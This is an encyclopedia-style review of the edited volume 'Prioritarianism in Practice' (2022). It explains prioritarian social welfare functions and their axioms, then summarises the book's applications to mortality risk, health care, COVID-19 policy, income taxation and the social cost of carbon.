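# "Prioritarianism in Practice" (2022), edited by Matthew D. Adler and Ole F. Norheim

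## The book and its case for giving priority to the worse off

*Prioritarianism in Practice* is a twelve-chapter volume on how governments might evaluate policy with a rule that gives extra weight to the well-being of people who are worse off. Philosophers call the view behind such rules prioritarianism. The editors are Matthew D. Adler, a professor of law, economics, philosophy and public policy at Duke University, and Ole F. Norheim, a professor of medical ethics at the University of Bergen. Cambridge University Press published the 688-page hardback in 2022 and a paperback in 2024.

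*Prioritarianism in Practice* came out of an international research network that the editors founded and whose members wrote the chapters. The network held conferences at Duke's law school and, in 2019, in Bergen. In their introduction, Adler and Norheim explain that philosophers and welfare economists had studied prioritarianism for decades, but few people had worked out what it would mean for policy. They call theirs the first book to do so.

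Six chapters each cover one policy field: taxation, health, fatal risks, climate, education and the COVID-19 pandemic (a late addition drafted during 2020). Another uses the rule to measure social progress, as an alternative to gross domestic product. The theoretical chapters cover the rule itself, how to measure well-being, and equality of opportunity. One empirical chapter reviews what the public thinks. Most of the applied chapters compare prioritarian results with those of utilitarianism, the view that only the total of well-being counts. Some also compare them with the results of benefit-cost analysis (BCA), which adds up what people would pay for a policy's effects.

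### From a policy to a score

The contributors share one method, the social welfare function (SWF), a rule that ranks outcomes by the well-being of everyone in them. An analyst first identifies the outcomes a policy could lead to. Each outcome is a simplified description of society that covers each person's income, health, lifespan, leisure or whatever else the model includes. The analyst then converts each outcome into a list of well-being numbers, one per person, which in principle cover that person's whole life. These numbers must be comparable between people, both in level (Ann is better off than Bob) and in difference (Ann would gain more than Bob would lose). The SWF ranks the lists, usually by giving each a score. When a policy's results are uncertain, the analyst must also account for probabilities, and here prioritarians face an objection that utilitarians do not.

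For well-being numbers w₁ to w_N, the scores are:

- Utilitarian SWF: w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N.
- Prioritarian SWF: g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N), where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so that its curve always rises but ever less steeply.
- Atkinson SWF: the prioritarian sum with g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w when γ = 1. At γ = 0 it is utilitarian.
- Kolm-Pollak SWF: the prioritarian sum with g(w) = −e^(−βw), for β above zero.

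A larger γ or β means more priority for the worse off. Under an Atkinson SWF, a small gain to someone at well-being level w has weight proportional to w^(−γ). With γ = 2, a small gain to someone at level 10 counts four times as much as the same gain to someone at level 20. The relative weight depends on the ratio of the two levels, so an Atkinson SWF needs a well-being measure with a meaningful zero, which utilitarianism does not require. Under a Kolm-Pollak SWF, the relative weight depends on the difference between the levels, so it is the same for people at 10 and 20 as for people at 110 and 120.

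The third chapter covers where the well-being numbers come from. In its working-paper version, *Well-Being Measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021) mostly build them from people's own preferences. In the equivalence approach, the analyst looks for a reference situation that a person would find exactly as good as her actual one. A woman with an income of 30,000 and a bad back might be just as content with 22,000 and perfect health, in which case her "equivalent income" is 22,000. The other approach uses von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theory to turn each person's preferences between gambles into numbers, then rescales them to make them comparable between people. Somebody has to choose the reference situation or the scaling factors, and Adler and Decancq openly treat the choice of reference as an ethical one. The SWF method also works with measures of happiness or lists of objective goods.

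### Nagel's two children

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who in 1979 imagined having two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. The sick child could get treatment in the city, but the healthy child would flourish in the suburb and would gain more there than the sick child would gain in the city. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who made prioritarianism well known, later put numbers on the case: 20 for the healthy child and 10 for the sick one in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The prioritarian scores below were calculated for this reference.

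| Rule | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| Atkinson, γ = 1 | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| Atkinson, γ = 2 | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |
| Kolm-Pollak, β = 0.1 | −0.503 | −0.489 | Suburb |
| Kolm-Pollak, β = 0.2 | −0.154 | −0.172 | City |

So a prioritarian need not choose the city. Moving there gives the sick child one more point than the suburb would and the healthy child five fewer, and the sick child's gain outweighs the healthy child's loss only once γ reaches nearly 1.9. Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person and considers the next worst off only to break ties. It favors the city because the sick child would have 10 points there rather than 9, and it would do so even if the healthy child would have a thousand points in the suburb.

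Parfit used the case in his 1991 Lindley Lecture to distinguish two reasons for choosing the city. An egalitarian may choose it because the gap between the children is 10 points there and 16 in the suburb. A prioritarian may choose it because a benefit to the sick child matters more given her low level, and it would matter just as much if she had no brother. Parfit compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it equally hard if nobody lived lower down.

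That lecture started the philosophical debate, though a few philosophers had reached the idea slightly earlier. Economists had already been using the formula for about twenty years without the name. Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1969 and Anthony Atkinson in 1970 arrived at the two families above while relating measures of inequality to social welfare, and James Mirrlees used the exponential form in his 1971 paper on income tax. Atkinson derived his formula by requiring that measured inequality stay the same when everyone's income rises in proportion. He applied it to incomes, whereas the book applies it to well-being. The difference matters because utilitarians already have a reason to favour the poor when money is at stake, since an extra pound usually does more for a poor person. Prioritarians add that an extra unit of well-being counts for more when it goes to someone with less well-being.

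### Five axioms

In *Theory of Prioritarianism* (2022), the book's second chapter, Adler sets out the rule's formal commitments as five axioms. Only prioritarian social welfare functions (SWFs) satisfy all five.

| Axiom | What it requires | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | An outcome that is better for some and worse for nobody is better | Egalitarians who would accept pure losses for the sake of equality |
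| Anonymity | It makes no difference which person occupies which level of well-being | Theorists who want to reward individual effort |
| Continuity | If one outcome is better than another, tiny changes in well-being do not reverse the ranking | Supporters of leximin; sufficientists |
| Separability | People whom a choice does not affect make no difference to how its options rank | Egalitarians of all kinds |
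| Pigou-Dalton | It is an improvement to shift well-being from one person to another who has less, if nothing is lost on the way and the two end up closer together | Utilitarians; sufficientists, for transfers among the well off |

Utilitarians disagree with prioritarians only about the Pigou-Dalton principle. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, describes the transfer it concerns as "non-leaky", meaning that the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses. Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug give an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025). Four people have well-being levels of (10, 2, 25, 5), and a transfer of three units from the first to the second produces (7, 5, 25, 5). The total is 42 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them, but anyone who accepts Pigou-Dalton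 must judge the second better.

Parfit defended giving priority to the worse off by distinguishing the size of a benefit from its moral weight. Adler adds an argument that treats each person who would do better in one outcome as having a claim to that outcome. In a pure transfer, the two claimants have the same amount at stake, so if a person's level of well-being affects the strength of their claim at all, it must decide between them, and it favours the worse-off person. A utilitarian can reject that condition and hold that the claimant with more at stake should always win and that equal stakes mean a tie. That principle, combined with Pareto and Anonymity, yields the utilitarian SWF. In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler says only that the claims view "plausibly" yields Pigou-Dalton, which seems appropriately cautious.

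The philosopher and economist John Broome has questioned whether prioritarians and utilitarians disagree at all. If a prioritarian's transformed numbers g(w) are relabelled "well-being", her ranking becomes a utilitarian one. Prioritarians reply that the analyst must fix the measure of well-being first, on its own merits, and may not adjust it afterwards to suit the ranking. This works in principle, but it is demanding for the people who build the measure. Adler and Decancq concede that assigning numbers to the reference situations in the equivalence approach involves a normative judgement about how large differences in well-being are. A sceptic may fairly ask how much of any applied study's concern for the worse off comes from g and how much is already in the measure.

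Continuity is the axiom that excludes leximin. Suppose Darsh and a thousand other people have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from growing slightly worse or cure all the others of the illness. Under leximin, the pill goes to Darsh. In *Prioritarianism*, Adler and Holtug (2019) count Continuity among the defining axioms of prioritarianism. But some other rules violate Continuity without such extreme results, so the example is a stronger argument against leximin than for Continuity.

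### The editors' practical case

Adler and Norheim argue that a government could adopt a prioritarian SWF with little loss of convenience. Like the utilitarian rule, it gives every outcome a single score, so an analyst who faces uncertainty can work with expected scores. Leximin compares people one rank at a time and produces no such score, which makes it awkward to combine with probabilities.

Separability also saves work, because an analyst can leave out everyone whose well-being is the same whichever option the government picks, including the dead and people in distant places. The saving is probably smaller in practice, since most public programmes cost money that comes out of somebody's income. Still, without Separability, an analyst would need to know the well-being of the entire population for even the smallest decision.

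The editors think utilitarians get distribution wrong. In their example, Cedric is better off than Dahlia, and a policy would raise his well-being by slightly more than it lowers hers. A utilitarian must approve of the policy, however good Cedric's life is and however wretched Dahlia's is. A prioritarian may reject it, depending on Cedric's and Dahlia's levels of well-being, the sizes of the gain and loss, and the function g.

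The editors see flexibility in the last of these. Utilitarians give the worse off no priority and leximin gives them absolute priority, while a prioritarian can choose any degree in between by making g more or less curved. This helps a policymaker who already knows how much priority she wants to give, but the hardest question is how much to give, and the method leaves that open. Nagel's family moves to the suburb at γ = 1 and to the city at γ = 2, and the five axioms favour neither value. Two ministries could apply the same method carefully to the same data and recommend opposite policies because they chose different values of γ.

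### Objections from equality and sufficiency

Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends egalitarianism, rejects Separability. He thinks it is unfair for one person to be worse off than others through no fault of her own, and that judging this "comparative fairness" requires looking at everyone, including people the choice doesn't affect. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to an inhabited planet. In one version, the planet's people are much better off than everyone else in the universe, and in the other they are much worse off, but their own level of well-being and the benefit they would receive are the same in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more when the planet's people are worse off than everyone else, whereas a prioritarian has to value the benefit equally in both versions.

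Adler and Norheim respond that prioritarianism already embodies a concern for equity, through the Pigou-Dalton principle, and keeps the practical benefits of Separability. This is a weak answer to Temkin, who holds that comparative unfairness is a real moral consideration. The fact that ignoring it makes the analysis easier is no reason to think he is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has better replies. One is that the two asteroid cases differ only in that, when the planet's people are the best off, we have reason to regret that the minerals cannot go to someone worse off. Another uses a case in which Separability fails. Suppose a rule multiplies the lowest well-being level by three, the middle one by two and the highest by one, then adds the results to get a score. Able is at 50 and Baker at 100, and a policy would move them to 54 and 90. The policy does not affect Rick,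 who lives far away. If Rick is at 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If he is at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228. It is hard to see why Rick's level should determine what happens to Able and Baker. Parfit made the same complaint about a different rule, remarking that research into how well the ancient Egyptians lived cannot be relevant to whether to have children now.

Parfit also raised the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that lowers the well off to everyone else's level is in one way an improvement, although it helps nobody. Temkin accepts this consequence. He argues that the objection relies on the assumption that nothing can be better or worse unless it is better or worse for someone, and that this assumption fails when a choice determines which child will exist. Neither side has a decisive argument. Separability seems the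 safer principle when the unaffected people are long dead or far away, but this is less clear when they live nearby.

The dispute may matter less in policy than in philosophy. Any prioritarian ranking is equivalent to a ranking by total well-being minus some measure of inequality, so an egalitarian could use the same formula for different reasons. She would need a different formula only if she wanted a measure of inequality that makes the ranking of policies depend on people whom the choice between them doesn't affect.

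Roger Crisp objects to how prioritarianism treats people at the top of the distribution. His view, sufficientism, sets a threshold of well-being. People below it have absolute priority over people above it, and among those below it, the worse off have priority over the less badly off. Above the threshold, only total well-being matters. Crisp thinks compassion moves us to favour the poor over the rich but not the rich over the super-rich, and he sets the threshold at the level above which compassion no longer applies.

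Adler and Norheim challenge sufficientists to say where the threshold lies, and add that one can reasonably object to ignoring equity above it. Prioritarians face a similar problem to some extent, since they have to pick a γ and have no agreed way of doing so. But setting γ slightly too high shifts the weights only slightly, whereas misplacing the threshold gives some people absolute priority over others who are barely better off.

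Holtug gives an example that supports the editors' objection to sufficientism's lack of equity above the threshold better than their own brief remark does. Suppose well-being is proportional to length of life and 100 years is enough to reach the threshold. In one outcome, half the population lives 300 years and the other half 100; in the other, everyone lives 200. A sufficientist has to be indifferent between them, but if a life-prolonging drug could produce either outcome, most people would surely see some reason to share it equally.

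Crisp's intuition about the super-rich does expose a weakness in the formulas that the contributors use. With γ = 2, a person at level 100 gets four times the weight of a person at level 200, the same ratio as between people at 10 and 20. Under a Kolm-Pollak SWF, a gap of a given size gives the worse-off person the same relative priority at every level. A prioritarian who shares some of Crisp's doubts could choose a g that is almost linear at high levels and still satisfy all five axioms, but neither of the book's two standard families has that shape.

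## Fatal risks, health care and the COVID-19 pandemic

Safety and health policies mostly change people's chances, so a prioritarian must decide when to apply g. Ex ante prioritarianism (EAP) applies it to each person's expected well-being and then adds up the results. Ex post prioritarianism (EPP) applies it to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, adds up the results for that outcome, and takes the expected value of the totals. EAP and EPP may give different answers, whereas utilitarians get the same answer whether they take expected values before or after adding up.

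Suppose there are two people and g(w) = √w. Under policy P, a coin toss decides which person ends up with a well-being of 9 and which with 1. Policy Q gives each of them 4.5 for certain. Under policy R, a coin toss decides whether both end up at 9 or both at 1.

| Policy | Utilitarian | EAP | EPP | Expected equally-distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 10 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 4 |
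| Q: (4.5, 4.5) | 9 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.5 |
| R: (9, 9) or (1, 1) | 10 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 5 |

EAP ranks P above Q because each person's expected well-being is 5 under P and 4.5 under Q. But however the coin lands, P leaves one person at 9 and the other at 1, which a prioritarian with this g considers worse than both at 4.5. EAP therefore violates Dominance, the principle that a policy is better if its outcome is better in every possible case. EPP satisfies Dominance and ranks Q first, but it violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that a policy is better if it gives everyone better prospects.

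Utilitarians can satisfy both principles, but prioritarians cannot, which is partly why philosophers such as John Broome and Hilary Greaves prefer utilitarianism. Adler and Norheim reply that prioritarians can accept violations of ex ante Pareto in order to satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle. This defends EPP rather than EAP, although the applied chapters use both. The reply has some force against P, since somebody is certain to end up at 1 and we just don't know who. It has less force against R, which EPP also ranks below Q, because both people expect more from R than from Q and neither can end up worse off than the other.

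The third option, proposed by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, ranks policies by the expected value of the equally-distributed equivalent. An outcome's equally-distributed equivalent is the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. For two people with well-being of 9 and 1, it is 4, since √4 + √4 equals √9 + √1. This method ranks R first, then Q, then P, which counts in its favor if one agrees that R should win. It still violates ex ante Pareto, because it ranks Q above P, and it gives up Separability under risk, because each outcome's equivalent depends on the whole population.

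It also favors catastrophes, oddly, over scattered deaths. R beats P because the two people share the same fate, and by the same reasoning a small chance that a whole town dies is better than an equal expected number of scattered deaths. *Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich 2021), the working-paper version of the book's seventh chapter, calls this catastrophe acceptance. The public may not find it so strange, since a review by Treich and a co-author found that most studies of public attitudes did not support an aversion to catastrophes.

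### What a small risk of death is worth

Regulation of air pollution, roads and workplaces mainly provides small reductions in many people's risk of dying. In estimates for the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, such reductions made up 85 to 95 per cent of the quantified benefits. BCA converts them into money using the value per statistical life (VSL), the rate at which a person would trade money for a small cut in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $91 to reduce their risk this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9.1 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $9.1 million. This does not imply that each of them could pay $9.1 million to escape certain death, and few of them could.

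In the standard one-period model, a person with wealth c survives the period with probability p. Her well-being is u(c) if she survives and v(c) if she dies, where v(c) is the value to her of leaving money to her heirs. Her expected well-being is

U = p·u(c) + (1 − p)·v(c).

A small increase dp in her chance of survival adds [u(c) − v(c)]·dp to U. A small payment dc subtracts [p·u′(c) + (1 − p)·v′(c)]·dc, where u′ and v′ are the gains in well-being from an extra dollar if she lives and if she dies. The most she would pay for the increase is the dc that makes these two changes equal in size, and the VSL is that dc divided by dp.

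The counterpart for a social welfare function (SWF) is the social value of risk reduction (SVRR). Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, define it as the gain in social welfare per unit of reduction in one person's risk. It is the derivative of the SWF with respect to that person's p.

| Method | Value of reducing one person's risk | Effect of higher baseline risk | Effect of more wealth |
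|---|---|---|---|
| BCA (the VSL) | [u(c) − v(c)] / [p·u′(c) + (1 − p)·v′(c)] | Raises it | Raises it |
| Utilitarian | u(c) − v(c) | None | Raises it |
| EAP | g′(U)·[u(c) − v(c)] | Raises it | Depends on g |
| EPP | g(u(c)) − g(v(c)) | None | Depends on g |

Wealth raises the VSL in two ways. A rich person has more to lose by dying, which increases the numerator, and each dollar matters less to her, which shrinks the denominator. Utilitarians count only the first effect. Prioritarians count it too, but they give less weight to gains for people who are well off, and if g is curved enough, the lower weight outweighs the larger gain.

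A higher baseline risk raises a person's VSL because money is of less use to someone who will probably be dead. Higher risk also increases a person's priority under EAP, but because her prospects are worse.

Governments rarely apply BCA in this textbook form. Most use a single VSL for everyone in the country, and the public objected sharply when the US Environmental Protection Agency used a lower figure for older people. A comparison with the textbook method therefore makes BCA look more biased towards the rich than it usually is in practice. But a uniform VSL departs from the principle of adding up what people would pay, and it does not fix BCA's other weakness, that it ignores who bears the costs.

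### Income and age

*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much these differences matter in a simulated population based on US incomes and death rates. People in the simulation are aged 20 to 100 and stay in one of five income groups for life. The poorest fifth die at 1.5 times the average rate for their age and the richest fifth at 0.7 times. Well-being in each year of life is ln(income) − ln($1,000), where $1,000 represents a subsistence income. People spend what they earn each year, and later years count as much as earlier ones.

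| Method | Value of reducing risk for the richest fifth, relative to the poorest |
|---|---|
| BCA | About 30 times at age 40 |
| Utilitarian | 2.5 to 3 times at most ages |
| EAP or EPP, γ = 1 | About 1 to 1.5 times, rising with age |
| EAP or EPP, γ = 2 | About 0.5 to 0.7 times, rising with age |

The figure for BCA can be reconstructed from the utilitarian ratio of nearly 3. With logarithmic well-being, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, and the richest fifth earn roughly ten times as much as the poorest fifth. Multiplying this income ratio by the utilitarian ratio gives about 30.

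Adler and colleagues observe that a moderate degree of priority matches a widely held view about saving lives, that the young should come first and income should make no difference. The match is slightly less impressive than it seems, because income drops out as a result of the mathematical form. Suppose a person's well-being is the same amount, a, in every year of her life, so that T years give her aT. When γ = 1, the gain from living T years instead of S is log(aT) − log(aS) = log(T/S), which doesn't depend on a. Any effect of income that remains in the simulation comes from differences in survival and in how incomes change with age. Wanting income to make no difference is a reason to choose γ = 1, but the simulation gives no independent reason to choose it.

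The "fair innings" argument, which the philosopher John Harris described in 1985, is a better foundation for giving priority to the young. According to this argument, everyone should have an equal chance to reach a reasonable age, and any years beyond it are a bonus. Adler and colleagues use the term for a more precise claim, that a given gain in expected lifetime well-being matters more if it goes to a younger person. They quote a case in which a single dose of a drug would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. If well-being is proportional to years lived, a utilitarian is indifferent. Under EPP, the ten years count about three times as much for the 20-year-old when γ = 1 and about nine times as much when γ = 2, because she would otherwise die with much less lifetime well-being.

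Most young people also have more years to gain than older people, and utilitarians count those extra years too. But Adler and colleagues prove that, for two people who differ only in their year of birth, both EAP and EPP give the younger one a larger relative advantage than utilitarianism does.

In the simulation, though, almost all of the extra priority comes from EPP. For people on median incomes, the value of risk reduction falls with age in nearly the same way under EAP as under utilitarianism, because most 20-year-olds will live to 60, so their expected lifetime well-being is only slightly lower than a 60-year-old's. The VSL instead rises in early adulthood and falls later, because income does.

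Hammitt and Treich also report a simulation by Adler that includes the costs of a policy. The policy reduces the average risk of death in one year by 1 in 100,000, and the simulation calculates how much the policy could cost per person before it would do more harm than good. The population has equal numbers of people aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, whose incomes stay constant over their lives. A targeted policy gives one fifth of the population five times the average reduction and everyone else no reduction.

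| Who becomes safer | Who pays | BCA | Utilitarian | EPP, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Equal amounts | $91 | $48 | $78 |
| Everyone | In proportion to income | $91 | $77 | $159 |
| Youngest fifth | Equal amounts | $132 | $71 | $178 |
| Youngest fifth | In proportion to income | $132 | $108 | $360 |
| Poorest fifth | Equal amounts | $15 | $32 | $98 |
| Poorest fifth | In proportion to income | $15 | $51 | $201 |

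Protecting only the poorest fifth is worth $15 per head under BCA, a sixth of the value of protecting everyone. Under EPP, it is worth more than protecting everyone, whoever pays. How the cost is shared matters almost as much as who is protected. The acceptable cost roughly doubles under EPP when people pay in proportion to income, but does not change under BCA.

A prioritarian analyst needs a lot of information to reach these results, including how the costs of a regulation affect prices, wages and taxes. She also needs to know about people's pasts, because lifetime well-being includes the years they have already lived. If two neighbours have the same age, income and health, the one who grew up poor has the stronger claim to protection.

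### Paying for cancer treatment

Health economists usually compare treatments by cost-effectiveness analysis, which measures the cost of each healthy year of life gained. A healthy year counts equally whoever gets it, so the method is close to utilitarianism about health. It works less well when a programme also affects people's finances. *Prioritarian Analysis in Health* (Cookson, Norheim and Skarda, 2021), a draft of the book's sixth chapter, combines health and income in a single measure of lifetime well-being.

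They do this in two ways. One is equivalent income, where the reference situation includes a reference lifespan as well as good health. The other is equivalent life, the number of years with a reference income and good health that would be as good as a person's actual life.

The two measures can give different answers about who is worse off. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same income and the same health, both below the reference levels, but Ann cares more about health. She would give up more income than Ben to be healthy, so her equivalent income is lower. She would also give up less health to have a good income, so her equivalent life is longer. A prioritarian would therefore give priority to Ann when using equivalent income and to Ben when using equivalent life, and no choice of γ can settle which measure is right. Applied studies mostly avoid the problem by using average preferences within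 broad groups, as Cookson and colleagues do.

Looking at whole lives also changes who counts as badly off. A 100-year-old with skin cancer is badly off if one considers only her present health and the years she has left, but over her lifetime she is among the most fortunate people in the population. Health officials who speak of giving priority to "severe" illness usually judge severity by present health and remaining years, so a lifetime prioritarian would often disagree with them.

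The chapter's worked example is an expensive cancer treatment in a low-income country (Ethiopia, according to the volume's index). Either patients pay for it themselves, or the government funds it for everyone through taxes or compulsory insurance premiums proportional to income. Cookson and colleagues find that neither cost-effectiveness analysis nor BCA takes account of the resulting redistribution of income. Under either method, the case for public funding depends on its total effects, such as additional healthy years. The prioritarian SWF also counts shifts of income, health or well-being towards people with worse lives as a benefit.

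In a hypothetical group of ten people, each has $1,000, well-being is the logarithm of income, and one needs a $500 cancer treatment. If she pays, she loses 0.69 units of well-being. If all ten share the bill, they lose 0.51 units in total. The cost in BCA is $500 either way. A utilitarian therefore has a reason to share the bill, and a prioritarian has a further reason if the patient's cancer is likely to make her life shorter than the others'.

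BCA can give much worse results when it uses each person's own willingness to pay. Cookson and colleagues imagine a billionaire who would pay £1 billion for three more months of poor-quality life, and a million poor families who cannot afford £1,000 each to save a sick child. In theory, BCA would put the billionaire's treatment first. Health-sector analysts generally prevent this by putting the same price on everyone's healthy years, but they still count an extra pound of income equally for rich and poor.

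### COVID-19: lockdowns and vaccines

The book's last chapter, *Prioritarianism and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), appeared in June 2022. Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom finished its open version, *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), in December 2020, and its figures reflect what people knew then. They offer their model as an illustration and warn against reading policy recommendations into it.

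The model divides the US population into people under 65 and those 65 or over, and each age group into five income groups. If the government does nothing, 70 per cent of the population catches the virus, which kills 0.2 per cent of the younger group and 3.05 per cent of the older one. Poorer people are more likely to die. Among the old, the death rate is 4.96 per cent in the poorest fifth and 1.62 per cent in the richest. The alternative is a year of strict control that prevents every death but reduces GDP. Ferranna and colleagues ask how large a loss of GDP each method would justify.

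The model makes the trade-off starker than it was, because it assumes that an uncontrolled epidemic does no economic damage. In reality, as the chapter acknowledges, people would stay at home out of fear and businesses would suffer anyway.

Benefit-cost analysis (BCA) starts from what people would pay to remove their own risk. An older person in the poorest group would pay 38 per cent of a year's income, or about $6,200. An older person in the richest group, whose risk is a third as large, would pay 78 per cent, or about $119,000. Everyone's payments add up to 36.8 per cent of GDP.

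| Who bears the cost | BCA | Utilitarian | EAP (γ = 1; 2) | EPP (γ = 1; 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-65s, and the poor lose a larger share of income | 36.8% | 15.3% | 12.7%; 10.6% | 13.1%; 11.1% |
| Under-65s, in proportion to income | 36.8% | 26.4% | 23.2%; 20.3% | 24.0%; 21.3% |
| Under-65s, and the rich lose a larger share of income | 36.8% | 40.9% | 39.7%; 38.2% | 41.0%; 40.0% |
| All ages, and the poor lose a larger share of income | 36.8% | 16.2% | 13.5%; 11.2% | 14.0%; 11.9% |

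In most of these cases, a prioritarian would accept the least economic damage to stop the virus. About three-quarters of the deaths in the model are among people aged 65 or over, who have already had long lives, while the costs fall mainly on younger people and often on poor ones. Whether prioritarians favour more safety or less depends on who is in danger and who pays. In Adler's simulation of a small risk reduction, with costs in proportion to income, EPP supported more spending than BCA did.

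The acceptable loss of GDP depends much more on who pays than on whether the SWF is utilitarian or prioritarian. Under EPP with γ = 2, moving the burden from the poor to the rich raises the acceptable loss from 11.1 to 40 per cent of GDP. For any given division of the costs, replacing utilitarianism with prioritarianism changes the figure by about six percentage points at most. Utilitarians and prioritarians would therefore both advise compensating poor people for the costs of a lockdown.

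BCA's figure stays at 36.8 per cent of GDP in all four rows. Ferranna and colleagues calculate that if a loss of this size fell somewhat more heavily on the poor, it would cost the poorest fifth 79 per cent of their income and the richest fifth 26 per cent. BCA treats this as no worse than an equal percentage loss for everyone. The figure rises to 44.7 per cent if deaths are spread evenly across income groups. The policy then saves the same number of lives, but more of the people it saves are rich.

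The value of vaccinating a group depends on how well the vaccine works, how likely an infection is to kill the group's members, and their SVRR. None of the methods ranks people by risk of death alone. Textbook BCA tends to favour the rich. The utilitarian and prioritarian SWFs shift doses towards the poor, who face greater danger, and prioritarianism also gives extra weight to the young.

Even so, poor older people come first under prioritarianism, because their death rate is more than 15 times that of poor younger people, which outweighs the priority given to the young. Rich older people face only about five times the risk of poor younger people, so Ferranna and colleagues conclude that poor younger people may come before them.

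This reasoning is based only on the danger to the person vaccinated. In December 2020 nobody was sure whether, or how well, the new vaccines would stop people from infecting others. If they did, that was another reason to start with essential workers, who met more people and were often poor.

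## Income tax, climate, education and social progress

In the COVID-19 model, how a lockdown's costs were divided mattered more than whether the model used utilitarianism or prioritarianism. Governments divide most costs through taxes, so income tax design is an obvious place to apply a prioritarian rule.

### How much to tax

James Mirrlees set out the modern version of the problem in 1971. People differ in how much they can earn in an hour, but governments observe only their income. If a government could observe this ability, it could tax it directly, and people could not lower their tax by working less. If it taxes high incomes heavily, able people work less and there is less to redistribute. Mirrlees looked for the tax schedule that scores highest under an SWF, given that people choose their own working hours and the government has to raise a certain amount for other purposes.

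Tuomala and Weinzierl (2020), in *Prioritarianism and Optimal Taxation*, a manuscript of the book's fourth chapter, use the same SWF as Mirrlees, which adds up

G(U) = −(1/β)e^(−βU),

where U is a person's utility from consumption and leisure. This is the Kolm-Pollak SWF. A small gain in utility has weight e^(−βU), so at β = 1 a person who is one unit better off than another gets 37 per cent of the other's weight. At β = 0 everyone has the same weight and the rule is utilitarian. As β grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which considers only the worst-off person. Mirrlees used β = 0 in his main calculations "for simplicity", and utilitarianism has been the usual default since.

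Besides finding utilitarianism convenient, many economists accept an argument for it from William Vickrey and John Harsanyi. They argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody in society would choose the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the utilitarian choice.

In 2001 Emmanuel Saez published the most widely used formula for the best marginal tax rate T′(y), the share that the government takes of an extra pound earned by someone with income y. Slightly condensed, it is

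T′(y) / (1 − T′(y)) = [(1 − F(y)) / (ε·y·f(y))] × (1 − S(y)).

A higher marginal tax rate at income y raises money from everyone who earns more than y, a share 1 − F(y) of the population. It also discourages work among people who earn about y. The resulting loss is larger when those people earn more in total, measured by y·f(y), and when income responds more strongly to tax, measured by ε.

Ethical views affect the tax rate through S(y), the average social weight of people who earn more than y. A person's social weight is the value to society of giving her an extra pound, compared with spreading the pound equally over the population. It depends on how much the pound raises her utility and how much a gain in her utility counts. Prioritarians count a gain in utility for less when the person is better off, so S(y) is lower and the tax rate higher than under utilitarianism.

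Suppose the fraction in square brackets is 2. If people above y have an average weight of 0.5, the best marginal rate is 50 per cent. At a weight of 0.25 it is 60 per cent, and at zero it is 67 per cent. The rate can't go higher, because no prioritarian gives anyone a negative weight.

This ceiling helps to explain the results of the chapter's simulations. In the main set, utility is −1/c − 1/(1 − l), where c is consumption and l is the share of time spent working, and the government keeps a tenth of total income for other purposes. Each of the best schedules combines a basic income for everyone with a marginal rate at each level of earnings. Marginal rates tend to rise for all taxpayers as β increases, but going from β = 0 to β = 1 makes much more difference than going from β = 1 to maximin. Tuomala and Weinzierl measure redistribution by how far taxes and transfers narrow the gap between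 high and low incomes. By this measure, there is about as much redistribution at β = 1 as under maximin.

The results do not show that a mild prioritarian should tax almost like a follower of maximin, because even a β that looks low can give strong priority to the worse off. With β = 1, a gap of five units of utility gives the worse-off person about 148 times the weight. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the utility numbers, so if an analyst multiplies them all by ten, β = 1 has the effect that β = 10 had before. When Tuomala and Weinzierl used an Atkinson SWF instead, tax rates resembled those for β between 0 and 0.5.

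Under maximin, marginal tax rates fall as income rises. This is because maximin gives no weight to inequality between the middle and the top, so taxes on both groups matter only for the money they raise for the people at the bottom. Average tax rates still rise with income, and more steeply than in the other cases.

Marginal rates take a very different shape if utility is quadratic in consumption, rising with income almost all the way to the top, apart from a slight fall among the very highest earners at β = 1 and β = 2. The quadratic function curves less than the original one and is closer to those in empirical studies of how much people work. With the original function, even a utilitarian's marginal rates rise up to about the 98th percentile if abilities are very unequal.

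Greater priority for the worse off is therefore a fairly dependable reason for more redistribution, but whether marginal tax rates should rise or fall with income depends mostly on the assumed utility function. When the government needs more money for other things, a utilitarian cuts redistribution sharply, while a prioritarian with β = 1 hardly changes it.

### The social cost of carbon

Climate policy redistributes between generations. Its central number is the social cost of carbon (SCC), the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed as a loss of present consumption. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues, 2018) describes the calculation. An analyst projects how an extra tonne changes the climate, estimates the physical damage and its money value, and converts future money into present money. If the damage lowers social welfare by M and losing a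 dollar today lowers it by m, the SCC is M/m.

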